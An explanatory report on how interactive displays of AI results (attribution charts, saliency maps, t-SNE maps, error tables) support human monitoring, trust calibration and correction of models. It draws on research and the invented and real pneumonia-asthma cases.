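# Interactive visualization and human control of AI analysis results: evidence on mental workload and trust

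## What controlling an AI's analysis through a display involves

When an AI system analyzes data, a person has to decide what to do with the result. The result may be a prediction (a patient's risk of dying), a grouping (ten thousand customer complaints sorted into nine kinds) or a written finding (a language model's paragraph attributing a fall in sales to one region). People often see it through an interactive visualization, a graphical display that they can filter, probe, rearrange or use to send changes back to the system. For example, a bar chart on a screen is interactive if the viewer can click a bar to see the records behind it, or drag the bar to make the model recalculate.

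Visual analytics is the field that combines automatic computation with displays of this kind. It grew out of information visualization, which deals with abstract data such as networks, and scientific visualization, which deals with things that have a physical shape, such as body scans and wind flows. Its development sped up after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the US government wanted tools for intelligence analysts who had more information than they could read. The National Visualization and Analytics Center opened at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in 2004. A research agenda that Jim Thomas and Kristin Cook edited the next year defined visual analytics as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". In 2008 Daniel Keim and colleagues proposed that the computer should analyse the data first and show what is important, and that the analyst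 should then zoom, filter, analyse further and ask for details. This order affects the analyst's control because the computer has already filtered the data before she sees it, and she won't see what it left out unless she looks for it.

*Harder, Better, Faster, Stronger* (Hoque, Shin and Elmqvist, 2024) places the display between a person and an AI model, where it shows the model's output to the person and carries the person's input back. On the output side there is a "gulf of evaluation", the gap between what the screen shows and what the person can understand from it. On the input side there is a "gulf of execution", because the controls may not allow everything the person wants to do.

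### An invented patient

Suppose a hospital uses a model that estimates the risk of death from pneumonia. The model starts every patient at a base risk of 10 percent and then adds or subtracts percentage points. One patient, invented for this purpose, gets 8 points for age, 6 for low blood oxygen and minus 4 for asthma:

10 + 8 + 6 − 4 = 20 percent

The hospital admits patients whose risk is above 22 percent, so it would send this patient home. Without the asthma entry, which lowers the total by 4 points, the risk would be 24 percent and the hospital would admit the patient. That reduction looks odd, because asthma is a disease of the airways and a doctor would expect it to make pneumonia more dangerous.

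Suppose also that the model learned from the records of a hospital that sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. The minus 4 then reflects a real pattern in the records, but it is a bad reason to send an asthmatic patient home, because the low death rate came from intensive care that the patient would not get there.

### Four steps of control

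*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar on human oversight, divides the overseer's work into monitoring a system and intervening in it. For a person using a display, it helps to divide the work further into four steps: noticing that something may be wrong, understanding why, judging whether to accept the result, and changing or stopping it. Each step needs something different from the display, and a display that supports one step well can still make the next impossible.

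A doctor who sees only "20 percent" has no sign that the score might be wrong, since it looks like any other score. The display has to show something beside the result that could call it into question, such as the four contributions, the outcomes of similar patients, a wide error range, or a warning that the model has seen few patients like this one. Even then, a doctor who is busy with other work may miss the problem. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automatic systems, describes experiments in which people monitored highly reliable automation while doing other jobs and became worse at detecting its failures. The result was the same when the experiment was repeated with highly experienced pilots and with rarer faults. In another experiment, people whose only job was to monitor the automation caught almost all of the failures. A doctor who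 glances at a risk score between other duties is much more like the people who were doing several jobs. In a flight simulation, handing the monitoring task back to the person for ten minutes substantially improved the detection of later failures.

To understand the result, she needs reasons in terms she already knows and a way to test them. A breakdown of the score shows her the minus 4, and a what-if control lets her remove the asthma entry and watch the total rise to 24. Hoque and colleagues describe a tool of this sort, Outcome-Explorer, which draws a model as a network of causes and lets people set any variable and see how the prediction changes. But the arithmetic of the score only explains what the model did with this patient, not where the minus 4 came from. The display would have to lead back to the training records to explain that, and the records would have to show who went to intensive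 care.

The third step, judging, involves more than one patient's numbers. Lee and See sort the information that can support trust into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). In the pneumonia case, the doctor would want to know how well the model predicts deaths among asthmatics, that it works by adding points, and that its designers built it to predict deaths under the care patients usually got, whereas the hospital is using it to decide who gets care. A display could truthfully report excellent accuracy and still omit this mismatch in purpose, which makes the score unsafe.

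Last, the doctor has to be able to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes interventions that range from correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case or escalating a decision to retraining or redesigning the system. These differ greatly in how many patients they affect. If the doctor overrides the score, one patient gets a bed. If somebody deletes the asthma entry from the model, the predicted risk of every asthmatic patient goes up by 4 points. Before anyone confirms that change, the display should show how many of them would cross the 22 percent line. It should also let users undo the change, in line with a principle that Hoque and colleagues adopt from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, that actions should be rapid, incremental and reversible. With an AI agent, a language model that carries out many steps of an analysis with tools, the timing of an intervention matters too,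 because a stop button is of little use once the run has ended.

The first three steps cross the gulf of evaluation, and the fourth crosses the gulf of execution. Many displays help only with evaluation. In a hand-picked list of 23 tools, Hoque and colleagues credit all 23 with narrowing the gulf of evaluation and 17 with also narrowing the gulf of execution. The other six show people information but give them no way to act on it. One of these is Grad-CAM, which overlays a heatmap on an image to mark the parts that influenced a model.

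A tool that feeds a person's input back to the model and displays the updated result can improve decisions. TimeFork, which Hoque and colleagues also describe, lets a person sketch how one stock might move and has a model predict how the other stocks would then move. In its evaluation, 13 participants invested a virtual $100,000 at four points in a six-month period. They built better portfolios with TimeFork than they did by hand or than the fully automatic method did, and the tool remained useful even where the model predicted badly. This evidence is limited because the study was small, covered only a few periods in one stock market, and was run by the tool's designers. It did measure how well people performed, whereas the same group's evaluation of HaLLMark, a display that shows writers which parts of a text came from a language model, found that 13 creative writers felt a stronger sense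 of control.

Even a display that supplies everything above leaves part of the job to the person. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that overseers are effective only if they meet four conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to affect the system in ways that matter, and epistemic access is adequate knowledge of the situation, including what the possible interventions would do. A good display can provide much of both. Self-control, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains it, includes keeping one's attention on the task. A display can hurt this as easily as help it, since every added panel is one more thing to read. Researchers often measure that burden with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate their own workload. Fitting intentions means wanting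 to do the job properly, and a display can't make a doctor care whether the score is right.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting or rejecting the agent's output. Lee and See link trust to reliance through a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on. Self-confidence also affects reliance, since people who are sure of their own skill tend to work by hand when they have little trust in the machine. A doctor can also distrust the pneumonia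 model but follow it because eleven patients are waiting. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't replace a record of what people accepted.

Trust calibration means matching trust to what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust falls short of them, and both can cause harm. Lee and See give two examples. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost the benefit of them.

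Matching a person's overall trust to a system's capability is only part of calibration. Lee and See add resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes, and specificity is whether that trust applies to a particular function or moment or only to the system as a whole. If the pneumonia model is right for 95 percent of patients without asthma and 60 percent of those with it, a doctor who trusts it about equally for both groups has poor resolution, even if her trust matches the model's average accuracy. A doctor with high specificity would accept the points for age and oxygen but not the ones for asthma.

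Whether relying on an AI's advice helps or harms a decision depends on whether the advice is right, so there are four possible outcomes. Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice are the two good ones. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, which happens if the doctor sends the hypothetical patient home. Rejecting right advice is underreliance. In this example, "right" and "wrong" describe the advice, home or hospital, rather than the risk estimate behind it. A single patient can't show that an estimate of 20 percent was wrong, because most patients survive whether their risk is 20 or 24 percent.

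Researchers have several formulas for combining these outcomes into a score, but simple counts are enough to show how more trust differs from better calibrated trust. In an invented example, a model gives the right advice for 80 of 100 patients, and its display comes in three versions.

| Display | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Total accepted | Good decisions |
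|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| More persuasive | 78 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 96 | 80 |
| More informative | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 80 | 92 |

Doctors using the persuasive display accept the AI's result for 96 patients instead of 80, and they would very likely report more trust. But they make no more good decisions than before, and their overreliance nearly doubles. The informative display leaves total acceptance at 80 and adds 12 good decisions, because doctors now reject the AI's result in the right cases. Anyone who measured only trust or acceptance would therefore choose the persuasive display, even though it leads to fewer good decisions than the informative one.

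Matching the average isn't enough either. A doctor who knows that the model is right 80 percent of the time, and accepts a random 80 percent of its advice, ends up with 64 right acceptances and 4 right rejections: 68 good decisions, fewer than the 80 she would get by accepting everything. What she needs is some way of telling the cases apart. (The counts also treat all errors as equal, which in a hospital they are not.)

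High trust isn't necessarily a fault, though. Lee and See report an experiment in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while people who scored low detected 18.7 percent, a result that surprised the field. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, though they say this still needs investigation.

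Research on visualization has sometimes confused calibrating trust with increasing it. In *Interactive Visualization for Fostering Trust in ML*, Chau, Endert and colleagues report on a 2022 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany about how displays affect trust in machine learning. Their abstract gives the aim as finding ways to calibrate trust, but a page later they praise interactive visualization for its potential to increase it. Laura Matzen of Sandia National Laboratories, one of the speakers, said that a user may fail to trust a model that would help, or may comply with it when it is wrong. Lee and See's advice is still the best short guidance: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

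### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires something close to the four steps. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can monitor their operation, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Providers must also enable these people to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

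Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a hypothetical case, a doctor who understands automation bias may still send a patient home if the screen shows only "20 percent".

The article's requirements do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment in force by the end of July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, gives a date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

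## How displays show what a model predicts and why

The invented pneumonia score is easy to display because the model only adds points, so a chart of the four contributions shows the whole calculation. Many models combine their inputs in more complicated ways, for instance by treating low blood oxygen as dangerous mainly in patients over 70. A display of such a model has to leave something out, and a doctor deciding whether to accept the result needs to know what is missing.

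### Feature attribution charts

A feature attribution chart explains one prediction with one bar for each input. Bars extend right for inputs that raised the prediction and left for inputs that lowered it. A common way to calculate the bars is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a team earns among its members.

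The calculation starts from a base value, which is what the model would predict on average if it knew nothing about the patient. The software then adds the inputs one at a time and records how far each one moves the prediction. Since the size of the move depends on which inputs came earlier, the software averages over all possible orders. For input i, the result is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

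F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. f(S) is the prediction when the model is given only the inputs in S, so the second bracket is the change in the prediction when input i is added. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Take a model with two inputs that predicts 10 with neither, 18 with A alone, 16 with B alone and 30 with both. If A comes first, it adds 8 and B then adds 12. If B comes first, it adds 6 and A then adds 14. Each order has a weight of one half:

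A: ½ × 8 + ½ × 14 = 11

B: ½ × 6 + ½ × 12 = 9

The chart shows a base of 10 and bars of 11 and 9, which add up to 30. But A and B are worth only 8 and 6 on their own, and that would bring the prediction to 24. The other 6 points arise only when A and B occur together. The Shapley value splits an interaction like this equally among the inputs involved, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, so A and B each get 3 of the 6 points and the interaction vanishes from the chart. A model with no interaction at all can produce the same bars:

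| Model | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Bar for A | Bar for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With interaction | 10 | 18 | 16 | 30 | 11 | 9 |
| Purely additive | 10 | 21 | 19 | 30 | 11 | 9 |

If a hospital acts on any score above 18, removing A changes the decision with the first model, whose score falls to 16, but not with the second, whose score falls only to 19. The doctor cannot tell from the chart which model she has.

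One remedy is to give interactions their own bars. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes n-Shapley values, which assign a value to each group of up to n inputs. In the example, the bars would be 8 for A, 6 for B and 6 for the pair. However, the chart gets long quickly, since 20 inputs form 190 pairs.

Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley split is the only way to give each input one number so that the numbers add up to the prediction, a missing input gets zero, and an input's share never shrinks when a change to the model makes that input matter more. This is a good reason to prefer it to other ways of drawing one bar per input, but it doesn't show that one bar per input is enough.

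The formula also doesn't specify how to compute f(S), the prediction from only some of the inputs. A model that expects a blood oxygen value usually can't run without one, so the software has to supply the missing values. It can average over patients who resemble this one in the known inputs, or it can draw values from all patients, which is easier but can produce impossible combinations, such as a four-year-old who has smoked for forty years. The two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods.

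The point of comparison matters as well. If the software compares the person in the example with somebody who already has B, the base becomes 16, A gets all 14 of the remaining points and B gets none. That chart is as correct as the first one, because it answers a different question. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and propose a ten-item checklist of what to report beside the bars. They also cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A value of 1 would mean that both put the inputs in the same order, and 0 that the orders were unrelated.)

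Even when the explanation method stays the same, the bars can change with the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares linear models, which add up weighted inputs, with models built from decision trees. In a linear model, the bar for an input depends only on its weight and on how far its value lies from the average, so it can't reflect an interaction between inputs. A tree model can learn the interaction and spread it over the bars. The two models may still make identical predictions on new cases. If a hospital replaced one with the other, the bars could change while every score stayed the same, so a doctor shouldn't read the bars as facts about pneumonia.

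### Effect curves and what-if probing

An effect curve shows how the prediction changes as one input varies. To draw the curve for age, the software sets every patient's age in a dataset to 40, averages the predictions, and repeats this for 41, 42 and so on. The result is usually called a partial dependence plot. In a purely additive model, the curve has the same shape as the model's rule for age, and some tools let the user change the model by dragging the curve.

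With other models, the average can mislead. If a drug raises the predicted risk by 10 points for half of the patients and lowers it by 10 for the other half, the curve for the drug is flat, and a viewer would conclude that the drug doesn't affect the prediction. Drawing one thin line per patient reveals the two groups but crowds the picture. These curves also rely on impossible patients, because the software sets everyone's age to 90, including that of pregnant patients.

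What-if probing avoids the averaging because it reruns the model on a single edited record. In the two-input example, a doctor who removes A sees 16. If she also tries removing only B and then both inputs, she has all four predictions and can work out the 6 points that the bar chart hid. The answers are exact, but they cover only the combinations she thinks to try, and 20 yes-or-no inputs allow more than a million.

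She also has to remember that the probe shows only what the model would predict for a different record. Deleting the asthma entry raised the pneumonia score, but editing the record doesn't change the patient's risk of dying. How a different treatment would affect the patient is a causal question, and Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions answer such questions only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that rarely hold.

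### Saliency maps

A bar chart for an image would need one bar per pixel, so the display colors the image instead. The simplest saliency map uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a label such as "pneumonia" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Pixels with strong effects get bright colors. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image to produce a cleaner map, while Grad-CAM uses one of the network's last layers and produces broad patches. All these maps show which parts of the image influence the score, but not which features of those parts matter. A bright patch on a lung could reflect the lung's texture, outline or brightness. Many maps also omit the sign of the effect, so evidence for the label looks the same as evidence against it.

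A good-looking saliency map tends to highlight the object in the picture, so people can easily mistake it for a good explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the model has learned. In one test, they replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps at each stage. If a map depends on learning, it should degrade as the weights are replaced. In another test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 percent of those labels. If the map depends on learning, it should differ from that of a network trained on the true labels.

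Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network they scrambled. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. With two other methods, including Integrated Gradients, the signs of the pixel values lost their relation to the original map almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had become random, so a person looking at the map would still see a bird and approve it.

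*FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on detecting crop diseases, repeated the weight test on 40 images from its four apple classes. After the researchers randomized the final classifier, the rank correlation between the new and original Grad-CAM maps was 0.39, and it fell below 0.2 once they had also randomized the middle and early layers. For SmoothGrad, the correlation was still 0.75 at the first stage and 0.81 at the next, which suggests that much of what its maps showed came from the image itself. SmoothGrad maps had changed substantially in the 2018 label test. The sample of 40 images and one network is small, but it shows that a pass on one network doesn't guarantee a pass on another, so the check is worth running on the model a hospital actually uses. A pass means only that the map depends on the model, and the map may still misrepresent what the model relies on.

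Asking experts which maps they prefer can't replace such a check. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues (2024) showed medical professionals heatmaps for pneumonia X-rays and COVID-19 scans. They found Grad-CAM more coherent and trustworthy than LIME, which hides patches of an image and fits a simple model to the results, but they had doubts about using Grad-CAM in the clinic. Those ratings are useful for designing a readable display, but a map that only traced outlines could also have been rated highly.

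### Cues that nobody is looking for

People often use saliency maps to catch a model that relies on a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. In a 2019 case, Lapuschkin and colleagues saw that the saliency map for a model that distinguished horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark. They then found that the watermark appeared with only one of the two classes.

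Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether maps would reveal a cue to somebody who didn't already suspect it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, they planted cues (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in training images of hands, knees and dogs. They then compared models that had learned to depend on a cue with clean models that had not. Their similarity score is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

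When the tag was in the image and the model relied on it, the maps highlighted it. For hand X-rays, they scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. But the maps of clean models also highlighted the tag. In the dog task, plain gradient maps from the clean model matched the ideal map slightly better (0.76) than those from the model that used the tag (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not have known whether she had found a fault. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

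She would be worse off if the images she checked had no tag, because a heatmap can't highlight something that isn't in the image. For hand X-rays without a tag, the two models' heatmaps did differ under three of the four methods, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39, which count as weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb. But she would normally have no clean model to compare with.

The same researchers gave 200 people a dog-breed classifier and asked how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. For the faulty model, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3, the middle of the scale, with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned people about spurious cues. The only median below 3 was a 2, from people who had been warned and saw TCAV, a method that measures how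 strongly a model responds to a concept the user names, such as stripes.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. More recent work has largely stopped inspecting images one at a time. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into parts and combines this information with the saliency maps of a whole dataset, so that recurring parts stand out. The method found shortcuts that occurred in only a small fraction of the images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cuts images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between models. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces a prediction back to regions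 of particular training images, and reports that this exposed shortcuts that ordinary saliency maps missed. This is close to what the pneumonia doctor needed, which was a way to trace the odd result back to the records that produced it.

The watermark example now looks less convincing. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that how much a feature stands out drives attributions, and that its usefulness for the task matters less than people assume. If so, a display might highlight a conspicuous watermark even when the model did not use it, much as happened with the hospital tag in the clean models. A highlighted region is therefore a reason to run an experiment, such as removing the watermark and checking whether the prediction changes.

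### Two-dimensional maps of high-dimensional data

When an AI system sorts ten thousand customer complaints, it usually turns each complaint into a list of several hundred numbers, so that similar complaints get similar lists. People can't picture a space with hundreds of dimensions, so programs such as t-SNE (2008) and UMAP (2018) show each complaint as a dot on a flat map, where the dots tend to form clusters.

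In t-SNE, the software first turns the distance between each pair of records into a closeness score. For records i and j at distance d it calculates

p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

with the sum running over all records other than i. The width σᵢ adapts to each record so that everyone has about the same effective number of neighbors, a setting called perplexity that the user chooses. The software then averages the two directions into one score p for each pair, calculates a similar score q from the positions of the dots, and moves the dots to make the sum of p × log(p/q) as small as possible. A pair with a high p and a low q, meaning close neighbors that the map has pulled apart, adds a lot to that sum. A pair with a tiny p adds almost nothing wherever its dots end up. This is why the map keeps neighbors together and is careless about long distances. And because σ adapts,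 a tight group and a loose one can come out the same size.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves how far this can go. Adding the same constant to every squared distance in the data leaves the map unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between complaints of the same kind and 9 between complaints of different kinds, so the different ones are three times as far apart as the similar ones. Adding 100 makes the squared distances 101 and 109, so the different ones are only 4 percent farther apart, yet t-SNE draws the same clear clusters.

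The researchers also built such a twin for a real dataset of 2,638 cells. The twin's clusters were far weaker, but its map was practically indistinguishable from the original one. In another experiment, adding a single point at the center of the data destroyed a map with two clear clusters. Earlier proofs that strongly separated groups appear as islands still hold, but a viewer can't infer strong separation from the islands. A better program won't fully solve the problem either. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) shows that for many datasets, no map with a fixed small number of dimensions can preserve the neighborhoods.

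People who build visual analytics systems often use the maps for tasks they don't suit. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers for *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* and found t-SNE in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. They judged both methods suitable for finding neighbors, clusters and outliers, but not for comparing distances or densities, or for judging how well classes separate. In the complaints example, a manager may use the map to find messages like the one she is reading, but she shouldn't conclude that billing and delivery problems are related because their clusters lie side by side. The reviewed papers often drew such conclusions, and 44 percent gave no reason for choosing their method.

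Interviews with 12 practitioners suggested why. Several didn't know how to choose the settings, four knew of no alternatives beyond PCA, an older method that keeps large distances better, and three used UMAP because they thought that reviewers might object to anything else. The problem may be smaller outside visualization research. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), which covers biology, chemistry, physics and business, found PCA in much more frequent use there than t-SNE or UMAP. (PCA is no cure by itself, since Jeon and colleagues found it misused in about half of its cases.)

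Researchers disagree about how well t-SNE shows outliers. Jeon and colleagues count finding outliers among its strengths, partly because of an earlier user study. Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE map can't show one point as extremely far from all the rest, and in practice they saw distant outliers appear inside clusters. Both groups can be right if Jeon and colleagues mean mild outliers. Extreme outliers are often the records an analyst most needs to see, and given the proof, analysts should look for them in the original distances.

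### Error tables and linked views

Unlike the displays described so far, an error table shows whether the model is right, if the true outcomes are known. It compares past predictions with what happened and splits the results by subgroup. With the accuracy rates from the earlier pneumonia example, 900 patients without asthma (95 percent right) and 100 with it (60 percent right) give an overall accuracy of 91.5 percent. That figure looks reassuring, but most doctors would hesitate to rely on the model if they saw the row for asthma.

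The table doesn't show individual cases, and a single accuracy figure combines two kinds of mistake: sending home someone who needed a bed and admitting someone who didn't. Percentages are less reliable for small groups. A model that is right in 12 of 20 cases is also 60 percent accurate, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. The table includes only the groups someone thought to define, so if the model fails for asthmatics over 70 who take a particular drug, the table won't show it until someone adds a row for them.

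Linked views help with this by connecting several displays of the same records. The doctor selects the 40 asthma patients for whom the advice was wrong, and the tool highlights them in the map, the effect curves and the list of records. She may notice that most of them are over 70 and split the table again. Jeon and colleagues report that users of visual analytics systems typically work in the opposite direction, drawing a loop around an island on a t-SNE or UMAP map and then studying the selected records in other charts. If the island is an artifact of the map, every linked chart shows a group that doesn't exist, and the charts will seem to agree because they all show the same selection. To help users check the map, Chatzimparmpas (2020) developed *t-viSNE*, which adds views beside it that show how well it has preserved distances and neighborhoods, and how dense each area was in the original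 data.

### How people read attribution charts

A correct chart can still mislead people who don't know what it shows, even if they are experts. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using attribution charts and effect curves, and surveyed another 197. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much.

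For *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while guessing what an AI had predicted about wines, forests or people's incomes. The students saw five inputs per case and, depending on the condition, either no explanation, the importance of each input without a direction, or an attribution chart with signed bars. With signed bars, they all used roughly the same method of adding up the bars, often looking only at the longest ones. With unsigned importance scores, they improvised. Some recalled earlier cases with similar values, and a few looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the inputs, which can't work reliably because an input's importance depends on its value.

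An online study with 335 people confirmed the pattern on a larger scale. The researchers had excluded another 165, a third of all recruits, for failing a simple comprehension check, so the results describe only people who could read the charts. They fitted a model of each strategy to each person's answers and set aside the 14 percent who seemed to answer at random. Among the remaining participants, everyone who saw signed bars fitted the adding strategy. Of those who saw unsigned scores, 22 to 35 percent, depending on the dataset, fitted a strategy that ignored the explanation. People with signed bars guessed the AI's output significantly better than people with no explanation. When the researchers removed the bars, only 32 to 65 percent kept reasoning in terms of contributions.

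The success with signed bars is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. SHAP bars add up to the prediction by design, so anyone who can add can get the prediction right without knowing how the model works or whether it is correct. Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge that their task left out counterfactual questions, which ask what the model would predict if an input changed. In the chart for the two-input model, adding 10, 11 and 9 gives the correct prediction, 30. But leaving out A's bar to work out the prediction without A gives 19, when the model actually predicts 16.

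## How people correct a model through its display

A doctor who notices the minus 4 for asthma can overrule the score for her patient, but the model will make the same mistake with the next patient who has asthma. Correcting the model itself requires a loop in which the display shows a fault, she changes something, the software updates the model, and the display shows the effect.

If the fault comes from mislabeled records, such as X-rays filed under the wrong diagnosis, she can relabel them and retrain the model. If the model gives an input too much influence, she can reduce its weight. If the prediction depends on age in an implausible way, she can redraw the effect curve for age. In a model that only adds up points, a new weight or curve takes effect at once, while retraining on new labels can also change every other part of the model. Relabeling would not fix the asthma problem, because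 the asthmatic patients in the records did survive and their labels are correct. With an AI agent, the person usually redirects the run and leaves the model as it is.

### The real asthma case

The invented pneumonia model simplifies a real case. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients outside the hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate, but nobody could tell how they reached their predictions. Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

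Rich Caruana, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, and his colleagues made the case well known in a 2015 paper. In slides for a later keynote, Caruana (2017) explained that doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek care sooner. According to the abstract of a talk on the case, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, asthmatics have less risk "only if we treat them quickly and aggressively".

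The researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky for real patients and used logistic regression, a simpler method. The networks had probably learned the asthma pattern too. Caruana worried that even if the researchers could remove it, the networks might contain other bad patterns that the rules had missed. Caruana (2022) later found such patterns in a model made of readable curves. A history of chest pain, a history of heart disease and an obstructed airway also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients got urgent care too. Correcting only the asthma entry would have left these patterns in place.

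Whether the pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana describes the original model as correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually get. The insurer should keep the minus 4, but the hospital should not use it to decide who gets care.

### Testing an edit

Setting the asthma entry to zero raises the invented patient's risk from 20 to 24 percent, which is above the admission line of 22, so the patient is admitted. All asthmatics gain the same 4 points, but the advice changes only for those who scored above 18 and no higher than 22 before the change. If the records contained 1,000 asthmatics and 90 of them fell in that range, the hospital would have needed beds for 90 more people, and if it was full, other patients would have had to wait. A good display would list the 90 so the doctor could open some of their records and check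 whether she would have admitted them.

Comparing the predictions with actual deaths would be misleading here, because the asthmatics received intensive care and the hospital needs to know how they would do without it. Suppose that 80 of the 1,000 asthmatics died and that the original model gave them an average risk of 8 percent, which is exactly right. The edited model gives them an average risk of 12 percent, which predicts 120 deaths, 40 too many. An error table would therefore make the doctor's edit look harmful.

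Records of asthmatics who received ordinary care, perhaps at another hospital, would be better evidence. Even these records could be misleading, since doctors may have chosen ordinary care for less ill patients. The cleanest data would come from deliberately withholding intensive care from asthmatics, which, as Caruana notes, would be unethical.

Changing the entry to zero is also a guess, because it assumes that asthma makes no difference to the risk, while most doctors would expect asthma to raise it. If the right entry were plus 3, a patient with asthma who scored 17 under the original model should score 24. With the entry at zero he scores 21, so the hospital would still send him home.

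Deleting asthma from the data and retraining the model could be worse than editing the entry. Patients with asthma often have an inhaler prescription, and if the prescription is among the inputs, the retrained model can subtract the same points for that instead, where nobody would be checking for the error. A hospital could guard against this by running the old and new models side by side for a few months, without acting on the new one, and having doctors review every patient on whom the two disagree.

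### Explanatory debugging and GAM Changer

Researchers have built tools for this kind of correction for more than a decade. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) proposed that the system explain each prediction to the user, and that the user then explain the necessary corrections back to the system.

A program that files customer complaints might put "my phone won't charge" under billing. In an ordinary system, the user can only move the message to the right folder, which may not be enough for the model to learn why it belongs there. If the program shows her that the word "charge" led to the error, she can lower that word's weight, which affects every message that contains it. This is faster than refiling messages one by one, but riskier, because complaints about a wrong charge on a bill become harder to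 identify.

Explanatory debugging combines explanations with a new way to make corrections. In an evaluation, it increased people's understanding of the system by 52 percent. At best, they also corrected its mistakes twice as efficiently as people who used a traditional learning system. This is good evidence that the approach can work, since the comparison measured the corrections themselves as well as people's opinions of them. But comparing the whole approach with a traditional system can't show how much the explanations and the new correction method each contributed.

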